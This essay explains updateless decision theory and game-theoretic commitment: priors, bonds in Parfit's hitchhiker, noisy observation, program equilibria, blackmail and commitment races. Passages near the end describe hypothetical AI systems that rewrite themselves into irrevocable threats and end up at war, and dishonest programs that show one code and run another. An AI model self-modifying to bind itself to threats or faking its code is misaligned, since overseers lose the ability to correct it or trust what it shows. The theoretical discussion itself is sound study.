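Demski and colleagues want UDT to treat calculations as it treats the tosses in Version A, acting as though it had updated whenever that helps. They don't yet know how to guarantee this. One obstacle is that the results of thinking don't come as a list of observations. They propose to treat the agent's entire set of beliefs as the observation, but a statement listing all those beliefs is longer than any statement the agent currently has beliefs about.

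A natural compromise is an agent that, like UDT, doesn't update on observations but does update on all its calculations. It would pay Omega when the request depends on a coin toss, and it would never bet that 91 is prime after dividing it by 7. But it would refuse to pay when the request depends on a digit of pi it had calculated, and it would take both boxes from a predictor it could simulate. To do better in those cases, it would have to bind itself to a choice before doing the calculation.

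In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), Wyeth asks how far back an updateless agent should place its prior. The updateless decision theorists he spoke to did not agree. On the strongest view, the agent should honour commitments it would have made before it existed, since others may have examined its code when deciding whether to create it. But at that point it would have known nothing about the universe except perhaps what pure reason can establish. If the prior includes early beliefs about mathematics, the agent may follow a foolish strategy forever because it was once wrong about a theorem.

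Wyeth also considers placing the prior shortly after the agent is created, when it knows some basic facts. He argues that the agent still couldn't make all its commitments at that point, because no agent can think through every possible commitment at once. It has to work some of them out later and apply them retroactively.

Even a reasonable prior can cause problems if the agent never revises it. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes an agent that pays Omega for a coin toss and is asked a week later to pay again for the same toss. The agent remembers how the coin landed, but its prior still gives each side one half, so it has as much reason to pay as it did the first time. If Omega asked for $100 every week for a year, the agent would pay $5,200 for a single toss.

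*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) suggests a more flexible rule. When an agent becomes aware of a possibility it had never conceived of, it revises its prior to include that possibility and uses the revised prior to reconsider its commitments. An agent that had never imagined Omega or No-mega, the being that rewards anyone who would have refused Omega, would give both some probability once it thought of them. It would presumably not treat Omega's appearance as evidence against No-mega, since that would be ordinary updating. So it would pay Omega only if it considered No-mega sufficiently unlikely.

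Wyeth prefers that agents stop making commitments retroactively. He proposes "Son of EDT" instead, in which an agent uses evidential decision theory to choose a policy for the future based on everything it knows at the time. Such an agent does well in problems like Newcomb's if it anticipates them. It can still make foolish commitments if it can rewrite itself from its first moment, when it knows almost nothing. Wyeth compares this to handing a newborn a screwdriver. But the agent may have to do a lot of mathematics before it realizes that it should modify itself, and by then its beliefs may be much better.

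For Son of EDT, the order of events matters again. If it hears of Omega's offer at ten o'clock and calculates the digit of pi at eleven, it should commit before eleven to paying. If it calculates the digit first, finds that it is even and then hears of the offer, it will keep its $100.

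## Showing a commitment to players who cannot follow the reasoning

Omega and Newcomb's predictor know what an agent will do, however it reaches its decision. Most people can't predict each other that well. They respond to what they can check, so an agent that would keep its word anyway may still need to sign a contract or post a bond that others can see.

### A ride out of the desert

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the desert case that Schmied used for his great commitment, the driver is a near-perfect predictor. An ordinary driver knows much less about whether the rider will pay. Suppose that the rescue costs him $200 in fuel and lost time, and that the rider promises him $1,000 in the city, where he can't make her pay. If he cares only about money and thinks she will pay with probability *p*, stopping is worth 1,000*p* − 200 dollars to him, so he stops only if *p* is above 20 per cent.

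The rider follows updateless decision theory (UDT) and would pay. She tells the driver that her prior favours a policy of paying, so she will still pay once she is safe. The driver doesn't follow the argument, and he suspects that a cheat could recite it just as well. He puts the chance of payment at 10 per cent. If she could instead show him a bond under which she forfeits $1,500 unless he gets his money, he would put it at 90 per cent. He would still have some doubt because the bond could be forged or her bank account could be empty.

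| What the driver can go on | His estimate that she will pay | Value of stopping, to him | What he does | What she would do in the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her explanation | 10% | −$100 | Drives on | Pay |
| A bond he can inspect | 90% | $700 | Stops | Pay |

This rider would do the same thing in the city without the bond, so by the earlier test the bond is not a self-modification, but it saves her life. The proofs that self-modification adds nothing don't show that the bond is useless, because under the fairness assumption other players can respond to what an agent outwardly does, and showing a bond is an outward act.

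The bond is useful only because it moves the driver past 20 per cent. If her explanation had left him at 30 per cent, he would have stopped anyway, and she would have wasted any fee she paid for the bond.

A LessWrong commenter called outward commitments a "crutch". He was discussing a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In his version, each player could either save a billion people or give that up in the hope that the other player would save two billion. He thought that a person who would cooperate with another cooperator can act well without a precommitment. It is fairly easy to be such a person but much harder to prove it to a stranger.

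Someone replied that his opponent was not a mind-reader, and calculated how often partners would have to believe an honest player for honesty to save more lives than lying. If partners cooperate when they believe you will, a liar whom they believe with probability *L* saves 1 + 2*L* billion people on average, because he saves three billion when they believe him and one billion otherwise. An honest player whom they believe with probability *H*, and who knows whether they do, saves 1 + *H* billion on average. Honesty therefore saves more lives only if *H* is more than twice *L*, so if partners believe a good liar 30 per cent of the time, they must believe the honest player more than 60 per cent of the time.

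### Signals and devices

The hitchhiker's bond can work as a signal by changing what the driver believes about a strategy the rider already has. It can also work as a commitment device, because a rider tempted to keep her $1,000 would forfeit $1,500 by doing so. Other arrangements work in only one of these ways.

| Arrangement | Rider who would pay anyway | Rider who would otherwise cheat |
|---|---|---|
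| A record of debts she has repaid | Convinces the driver, and she pays | She can seldom produce one |
| A bond the driver can inspect | Convinces the driver, and she pays | Convinces the driver, and she pays to avoid the forfeit |
| A bond the driver never sees | He drives on | He drives on, though she would now have paid |

With the bond posted, both cheats and honest riders would pay, so the driver no longer needs to know which kind he has met. He couldn't learn that from the bond anyway, because cheats would post it as readily as honest riders. A record of repaid debts doesn't change anyone's incentives, so it helps him only if cheats have trouble producing one.

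How hard the evidence must be for cheats to produce depends on the driver's starting estimate that the rider is honest. If he starts at 10 per cent, he expects one honest rider for every nine cheats. To raise his estimate to 20 per cent, or one for every four, the rider needs evidence that honest riders produce at least 2.25 times as often as cheats do. To raise it to 90 per cent, she needs evidence that they produce at least 81 times as often.

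The commenter who spoke of a crutch expected honest people to be believed eventually, because they can draw on any fact for support while a liar has to maintain an invention. He conceded that this might take too long. Suppose each statement the rider makes is only 1.1 times as likely to come from an honest person as from a cheat. Before the driver leaves, she then needs to make nine independent statements to raise the probability that she is honest above 20 per cent, and 47 to raise it to 90 per cent.

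He also suggested that people could cooperate without any device if they could pick partners from a register on which 99 per cent of the names belonged to known cooperators. His critic answered that a register works through reputation, so it turns a single encounter into one of a series, and that it wouldn't help much in a last encounter or an isolated one. The objection seems right about players who are honest only to protect their reputation, but someone who would cooperate anyway could still benefit from being on the list.

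Game theorists studied commitment devices long before these forum arguments. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, trace the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote an essay on bargaining in 1956 and a book on conflict in 1960. In their example, a player hands the game over to an agent with irreversible instructions. They compare this to using sports agents, and to airlines posting a limited menu of options on the web so that customers can't raise others. A customer can easily believe that a cashier has no authority to lower a price, but will find it harder to believe that the shop's owner would refuse a profitable offer, even if the owner swears he has made up his mind and really has.

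Threats raise the same difficulty as promises, because carrying out a threat usually hurts the person who made it. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a RAND Corporation study, lists four ways to make a threat plausible: the threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up something he would forfeit, make the victim unsure what would be rational for the threatener, or appear irrational. Unlike the first two, the last two change only the victim's beliefs, not the threatener's options or penalties. The study adds that a threatener may actually be irrational and so have no need to bind himself, though the victim still has to realize that he is irrational.

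A program that rewrites itself also has to convince the other players. It can show them its new code, but a dishonest program could show them the same code, follow it in tests, and do something else in the actual game. The other players need evidence that the code they have read is the code that will run. Without that evidence, they may not trust a program that follows causal decision theory even if it has rewritten itself to keep its promises.

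### When the other player may misread the move

People can see bonds and contracts but sometimes misread them. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, pointed out that models of commitment assume one player moves first and the next player observes that move perfectly. He kept the first assumption but dropped the second, and found that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the advantage of moving first.

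For example, a bakery chain might build a large or a small oven in a town before a rival decides whether to open a shop there.

| Chain's oven | Rival stays out | Rival enters |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Chain 5, rival 0 | Chain 3, rival −1 |
| Small | Chain 6, rival 0 | Chain 4, rival 1 |

Whatever the rival does, the chain earns one more with the small oven than with the large one. But if she can see the oven, a large one keeps her out, and the chain earns 5 instead of 4.

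Now suppose the rival sees the oven through a dusty window and mistakes one size for the other one time in a hundred. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player could improve on by changing their own strategy alone. Suppose there were an equilibrium in which the chain always built the large oven. The rival would be certain of the size before she looked, so if she seemed to see a small oven, she would assume she was mistaken and stay out. The chain would then do better to build the small oven and collect 6, so this is not an equilibrium. If neither player randomizes, the only equilibrium is for the chain to build the small oven and the rival to enter. The chain gets 4, the same as if the rival could not see the oven at all.

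Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on leaving out mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities. They showed that Bagwell's game has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation when the noise is small. In the bakery example, the chain builds the large oven 99 per cent of the time. The rival stays out whenever she sees a large oven, and 49 per cent of the time when she sees a small one. When she sees a small oven, she is as likely to be right as wrong, so she is indifferent between entering and staying out. The chain gets about 4.99 from either oven, so it has no reason to change its strategy.

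The rival looks at the window here only because the chain sometimes builds the small oven. Similarly, a driver who was certain that every hitchhiker carried a valid bond would have no reason to read one, and hitchhikers could then skip getting a real one.

The bakery game also has a third equilibrium, in which the chain nearly always builds the small oven and gets about 4.01. So the theory allows the first mover to keep almost all of the advantage or lose almost all of it, and doesn't settle which outcome players would reach. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment with four versions of a game like Bagwell's, each with a signal of different quality, and finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players. Schlag and Oechssler (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, instead analysed many processes by which a population might learn or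 evolve to play the noisy game. Almost all of them allow the outcome in which the first mover has no advantage.

Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) found in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that, with more players, some equilibria of the game without noise may not survive a small amount of it. But barring coincidences among the payoffs, at least one outcome has a close counterpart in the noisy game. A little noise therefore doesn't necessarily destroy the value of commitment, but the committed player can't count on keeping that value.

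Randomizing can make a commitment more valuable if others can verify the probabilities. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, proved that a leader who commits to a mixed strategy before the other player responds does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game with simultaneous moves. In the bakery example, the rival stays out as long as the chain builds the large oven more than half the time. A chain that could prove it would do so just over half the time would earn almost 5.5 on average, compared with 5 if it always built the large oven. But the rival would see only one oven through the window, so she would have to inspect how the chain picks its ovens.

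Sometimes other players can't see the commitment at all. Kalai and colleagues mention an argument by Katz and Shapiro that an agent hired in secret can't change the equilibrium of a game. Fershtman and Kalai later found that such an agent can, under a stricter notion of equilibrium. But the hitchhiker could hardly rely on a bond the driver doesn't know about.

### Programs that can read each other

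A player who can't follow another's reasoning may still be able to check a short text. In 2004 Tennenholtz proposed a model in which each player, instead of choosing an action, submits a computer program that can read both players' programs before it acts. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, explains it with a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator 0. Both players can submit this program:

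```
if other_program == this_program:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

Two copies of the program match, so they cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though they play only once. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. He allowed only programs without loops, to keep them from simulating each other forever.

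The program only compares two strings of text, so it needs no account of why the other player would cooperate. That makes it easy to trust but also very rigid, since it would defect against a program that behaves identically but has one extra blank line. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) attributes this criticism to Peters and Szentes, and builds instead on work by Oesterheld, whose programs can cooperate with others that aren't exact copies.

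### Lawyers, advertisements and shared lotteries

Kalai and colleagues wanted a general model of commitments that depend on other commitments. Such commitments can be impossible to satisfy together, or can leave the outcome undetermined. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. If each player in a prisoner's dilemma promises to do whatever the other does, they keep their promises whether they both cooperate or both defect. Kalai and colleagues avoid these problems by letting a commitment depend on the other player's commitment but not on the resulting action. An advertisement must therefore specify a price for every advertisement the competitor might place.

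Their divorce example resembles the hitchhiker's difficulty. Each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer, hire a tough one, or act in person. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. With Fortnow's payoffs and negligible legal fees, a spouse gets the following.

| Your choice | Other hires a flexible lawyer | Other hires a tough lawyer | Other cooperates in person | Other is aggressive in person |
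|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Tough lawyer | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Cooperate in person | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Be aggressive in person | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

A flexible lawyer is at least as good as any other choice in every column, so both spouses hire one and get 3. A spouse who goes alone and cooperates gets 0 against a flexible lawyer, because the lawyer can't tell in advance whether she will cooperate or be aggressive. She may be as cooperative as the lawyer she could have hired, but the other side can see this only in the lawyer.

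Kalai and colleagues call such commitments voluntary because either player can refuse to make one and play the original game. They prove that, with a suitable set of devices, players in a two-person game can reach any feasible average payoffs that give each player at least what they could secure against a hostile opponent. This includes payoffs they couldn't reach by randomizing separately.

For example, suppose a market is big enough for only one of two firms. A firm that enters alone earns 10, each earns 1 if both enter, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. If each firm randomizes separately, the highest equal payoff they can expect is about 2.78 each, because sometimes both enter and sometimes neither does. The firms could expect 5 each by tossing a coin to decide who enters, but they would need a coin that both trust.

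The two firms can use their commitments to choose at random which of them enters. Each firm's device contains a number between 0 and 1 that the firm picked at random. The devices add the two numbers and discard the whole-number part of the sum. If the result is below one half, the first firm enters. Otherwise, the second does. Neither firm can bias the result, because adding the other firm's random number to any number it chooses still gives a random result. If a firm submits a different plan, the other enters anyway, and the firm that changed its plan earns at most 1.

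A commitment that helps the players may hurt other people. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work on shops that promise to match any competitor's price. This promise, which sounds good for customers, can remove the incentive to undercut and leave every shop charging the monopoly price.

### The effort of checking

Checking takes time, and Fortnow accounts for this in his model. He allows programs of any kind, but multiplies a player's payoff by a number slightly below 1 for every step its program takes. He suggests a discount of about one part in a trillion per step. At that rate a short comparison barely reduces the payoff, while a program that runs for a trillion steps keeps only about 37 per cent of it. A program that never stops gets nothing, so players have no reason to let their programs simulate each other endlessly.

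Fortnow's programs respond to an unexpected opponent by running it to see what it will do, then choosing the action that leaves it worst off. He proves that this supports a wide range of agreements, even in a game without an ordinary equilibrium. In that game, both players name a whole number. The higher number wins $100, and the players split the money if the numbers are equal. Each player can submit a program that names an agreed number if the other program is the expected one, and otherwise runs the other program and names a number one higher. Both players then get almost $50.

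The method fails if one player has nothing to gain from the agreement. In one of Fortnow's examples, a player can get 1 by acting immediately and would also get 1 under the agreement. Reading the other player's program would take a few steps, so she skips it. The other player then has no reason to keep to the agreement either. Likewise, a driver who would barely gain from the rescue might drive on rather than read a long bond.

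*Observable Strategies* (Wärneryd, 2009) shows that two players cannot each see the other's whole strategy if they may respond to what they see in any way they like. Suppose each player has *n* strategies, and a strategy specifies whether to cooperate or defect against each of the other's *n* strategies. There are 2^*n* possible sets of responses, which is always more than *n*. The same problem arises with infinite sets, because for any proposed set of strategies one can construct another strategy that differs from each of them in at least one response. Programs avoid the problem only because not every way of responding can be written as a program.

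Wärneryd proves that players can manage with much less, since it is enough for each to see which of a few classes the other's strategy belongs to. Two classes are enough to support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, as long as everyone in one class cooperates with others in that class. Players only need to know what the other would do to a cooperator, so they don't have to recognize exact copies of themselves. Likewise, the driver only has to see that the rider belongs to the class of people who pay, and doesn't have to understand UDT.

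Humans might have natural signs of this kind. Wärneryd discusses Robert Frank's suggestion that evolution favoured physical traits that reveal people's dispositions, and Paul Ekman's evidence that lies show in facial expressions people can't control. He doubts that such signs would stay reliable. If every cooperator had a green beard, a defector with one would do better than any of them, and his descendants would spread.

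Letting others inspect you can also reveal things you need to hide. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a country that could avoid a war by proving that its army is strong. But the inspectors would also learn the army's weak point, which their government could then attack. A strong country may therefore refuse inspection and end up in a war that both sides would rather avoid. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose commitments that disclose private information only to players who have made suitable commitments of their own. In the example, the inspectors' government would first have to bind itself not to use what it learned.

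### Who commits first

In *The Blackmail Equation*, the baron and countess can read each other's code, so both can prove their commitments. Their problem is the order in which they commit. Armstrong gives these payoffs.

| | Countess pays | Countess refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Baron reveals the affair | Baron −90, countess −110 | Baron −100, countess −100 |
| Baron stays silent | Baron 10, countess −10 | Baron 0, countess 0 |

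If the countess refuses, the baron loses 100 by revealing the affair and nothing by staying silent, so she can ignore his threat if he is still free to choose. Armstrong's baron therefore considers each of his four tactics as though she already knew it and would give her best response.

| Baron's tactic | Countess's payoff if she pays | Countess's payoff if she refuses | Her choice | Baron's payoff |
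|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal only if she refuses | −10 | −100 | Pay | 10 |
| Stay silent whatever she does | −10 | 0 | Refuse | 0 |
| Reveal whatever she does | −110 | −100 | Refuse | −100 |
| Reveal only if she pays | −110 | 0 | Refuse | 0 |

Blackmail, in the top row, gives the baron the most. Armstrong notes that between perfect decision makers he could add any horror to the threat, such as burning down his own palace, because she would pay and he would never have to carry it out. With less perfect players, this would be reckless. Once bound, the baron gains 10 if she pays and loses 100 if she doesn't, so the commitment is worthwhile only if he thinks there is more than a 10/11 chance (about 91 per cent) that she will pay. If he stood to lose 1,000 instead, he would need to be about 99 per cent sure.

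The baron's reasoning requires the countess to treat his tactic as a fixed fact. Armstrong, following Yudkowsky, calls this position a superior epistemic vantage, and argues that two players can't both have it over each other. Newcomb's predictor has it over the agent, who has to accept the rule for filling the boxes and choose one box or two. The countess's brother, an archduke, might have it over the baron. He could announce that he will shoot the baron for blackmailing her, and the baron would then treat this threat as fixed when choosing his tactic.

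The claim in the comments that whoever precommits first wins rested on similar reasoning. If the baron commits himself and the countess finds out, she loses 100 by refusing, so deciding later never to pay doesn't help her. If she commits herself to never paying and he finds out before making his threat, he would lose 100 by blackmailing her, so he stays silent. FAWS explained that being first means making sure the other player learns of your commitment before making their own.

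The sceptic replied that a strategy can include ignoring certain announced commitments. If the countess's code has always contained an instruction to refuse anyone who commits himself to blackmail her, the baron gains nothing by committing early. As with the hitchhiker, this protects the countess only if the baron can read and understand her policy before he commits himself. If he can't, he commits himself, she refuses, and both lose 100.

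FAWS suggested a subtler policy, under which the countess would pay a blackmailer only if he would threaten even someone certain to refuse and nobody had deliberately made him that way. She would give in to a natural fanatic, since refusing wouldn't deter him, but not to a baron who had turned himself into one. To apply this policy, she has to know how her blackmailer became that way, which is much harder to verify than what he will do next.

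The baron can also try to anticipate her refusal. In an example from one forum discussion, a newly elected mayor with dark secrets lives in a world where nobody can break a hypnotic suggestion. He has himself hypnotized on a live broadcast never to give in to blackmail, and would-be blackmailers give up. The practice spreads until every new mayor plans to do it on the first day in office. On the evening of the next election, a crime boss sends the winner a video of himself being hypnotized to carry out his blackmail even against a hypnotized mayor, so hypnosis would now only guarantee that the mayor suffers the harm.

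Committing early also has a disadvantage. *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing* (Van Damme and Hurkens, 1993) studies games in which players can move in either of two periods. A player who commits early forces the opponent to respond to that move, but gives up the chance to choose the best response to the opponent's move. The baron has both advantages because he commits to a rule before the countess acts and carries it out afterwards.

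### Racing to commit

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that the advantage of being first can lead players to commit before they know enough. He says that agents who choose only by expected consequences, ignoring how a situation came about, make threats whenever threats are likely to work. They also give in to credible threats unless a reputation for giving in would be worse for them. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, provided the other sees it. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

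As in FAWS's account, "first" here depends on what each agent has learned about the other by the time it chooses, not on clock time. If two traders mail each other final demands on the same day, neither is first, even if one wrote hers in the morning and the other in the evening. An agent that learns of another's commitment before making its own will adapt to it, so each agent has a reason to commit before it learns about the other, and even before it thinks hard about what the other is likely to do.

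As a group, the agents would do better to learn more before committing, but each has a reason to commit sooner. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about bargaining and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They have adopted slightly different rules for a fair division, so a demand that one considers reasonable is bullying to the other. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

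One objection is that agents clever enough to rewrite themselves would foresee this. Kokotajlo answers that they would weigh the danger against the advantage of committing early, and that this advantage makes them commit sooner than they otherwise would, when they may not yet be so clever. Another objection is that humans rarely carry out ruinous threats. He replies that people find it very hard to bind themselves for life, while a program can do so by changing its code and may also be able to prove more easily that it has. He describes his claims as vague and weakly held, and says he is not certain that the problem is big.

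One reply to his post is that commitment races arise only among agents that behave foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. Suppose two players have to divide $10 and get nothing unless they agree. You think $5 each is fair, but the other player demands $6. You can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the demand earns them slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average. If they demanded $9, you would accept with a probability slightly below 5/9. No demand above $5 earns the other player more than $5 on average, however early they commit to it. The same method would protect the countess. If the baron could see that she would refuse one time in ten, blackmail would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 to him, so he would leave her alone.

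When two people honestly disagree about what is fair, refusing at random also does less damage than refusing every time. If the other player sincerely thinks their fair share is $6, negotiations fail about one time in six, and the two players together lose $1.67 on average.

Other participants doubted that this solves the general problem. The player demanding $6 may have reasoned that softening the demand would lose bargaining power, and may have committed to it without knowing how you respond. In that case, your refusals cost you both money without deterring anything. One participant, who had worked on the question on and off since 2009, did not know how to turn the reply into a general decision theory. Another proposal would give every commitment a waiting period before it becomes binding, so that players could see one another's commitments and withdraw their own. Its author admitted that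 this could start new races over the final decision.

Kokotajlo also mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets. He asks how badly that might have gone if she could have committed to it. When he first learned about updateless reasoning, he resolved to follow it from then on. He now says he is glad he couldn't actually commit to anything at the time.
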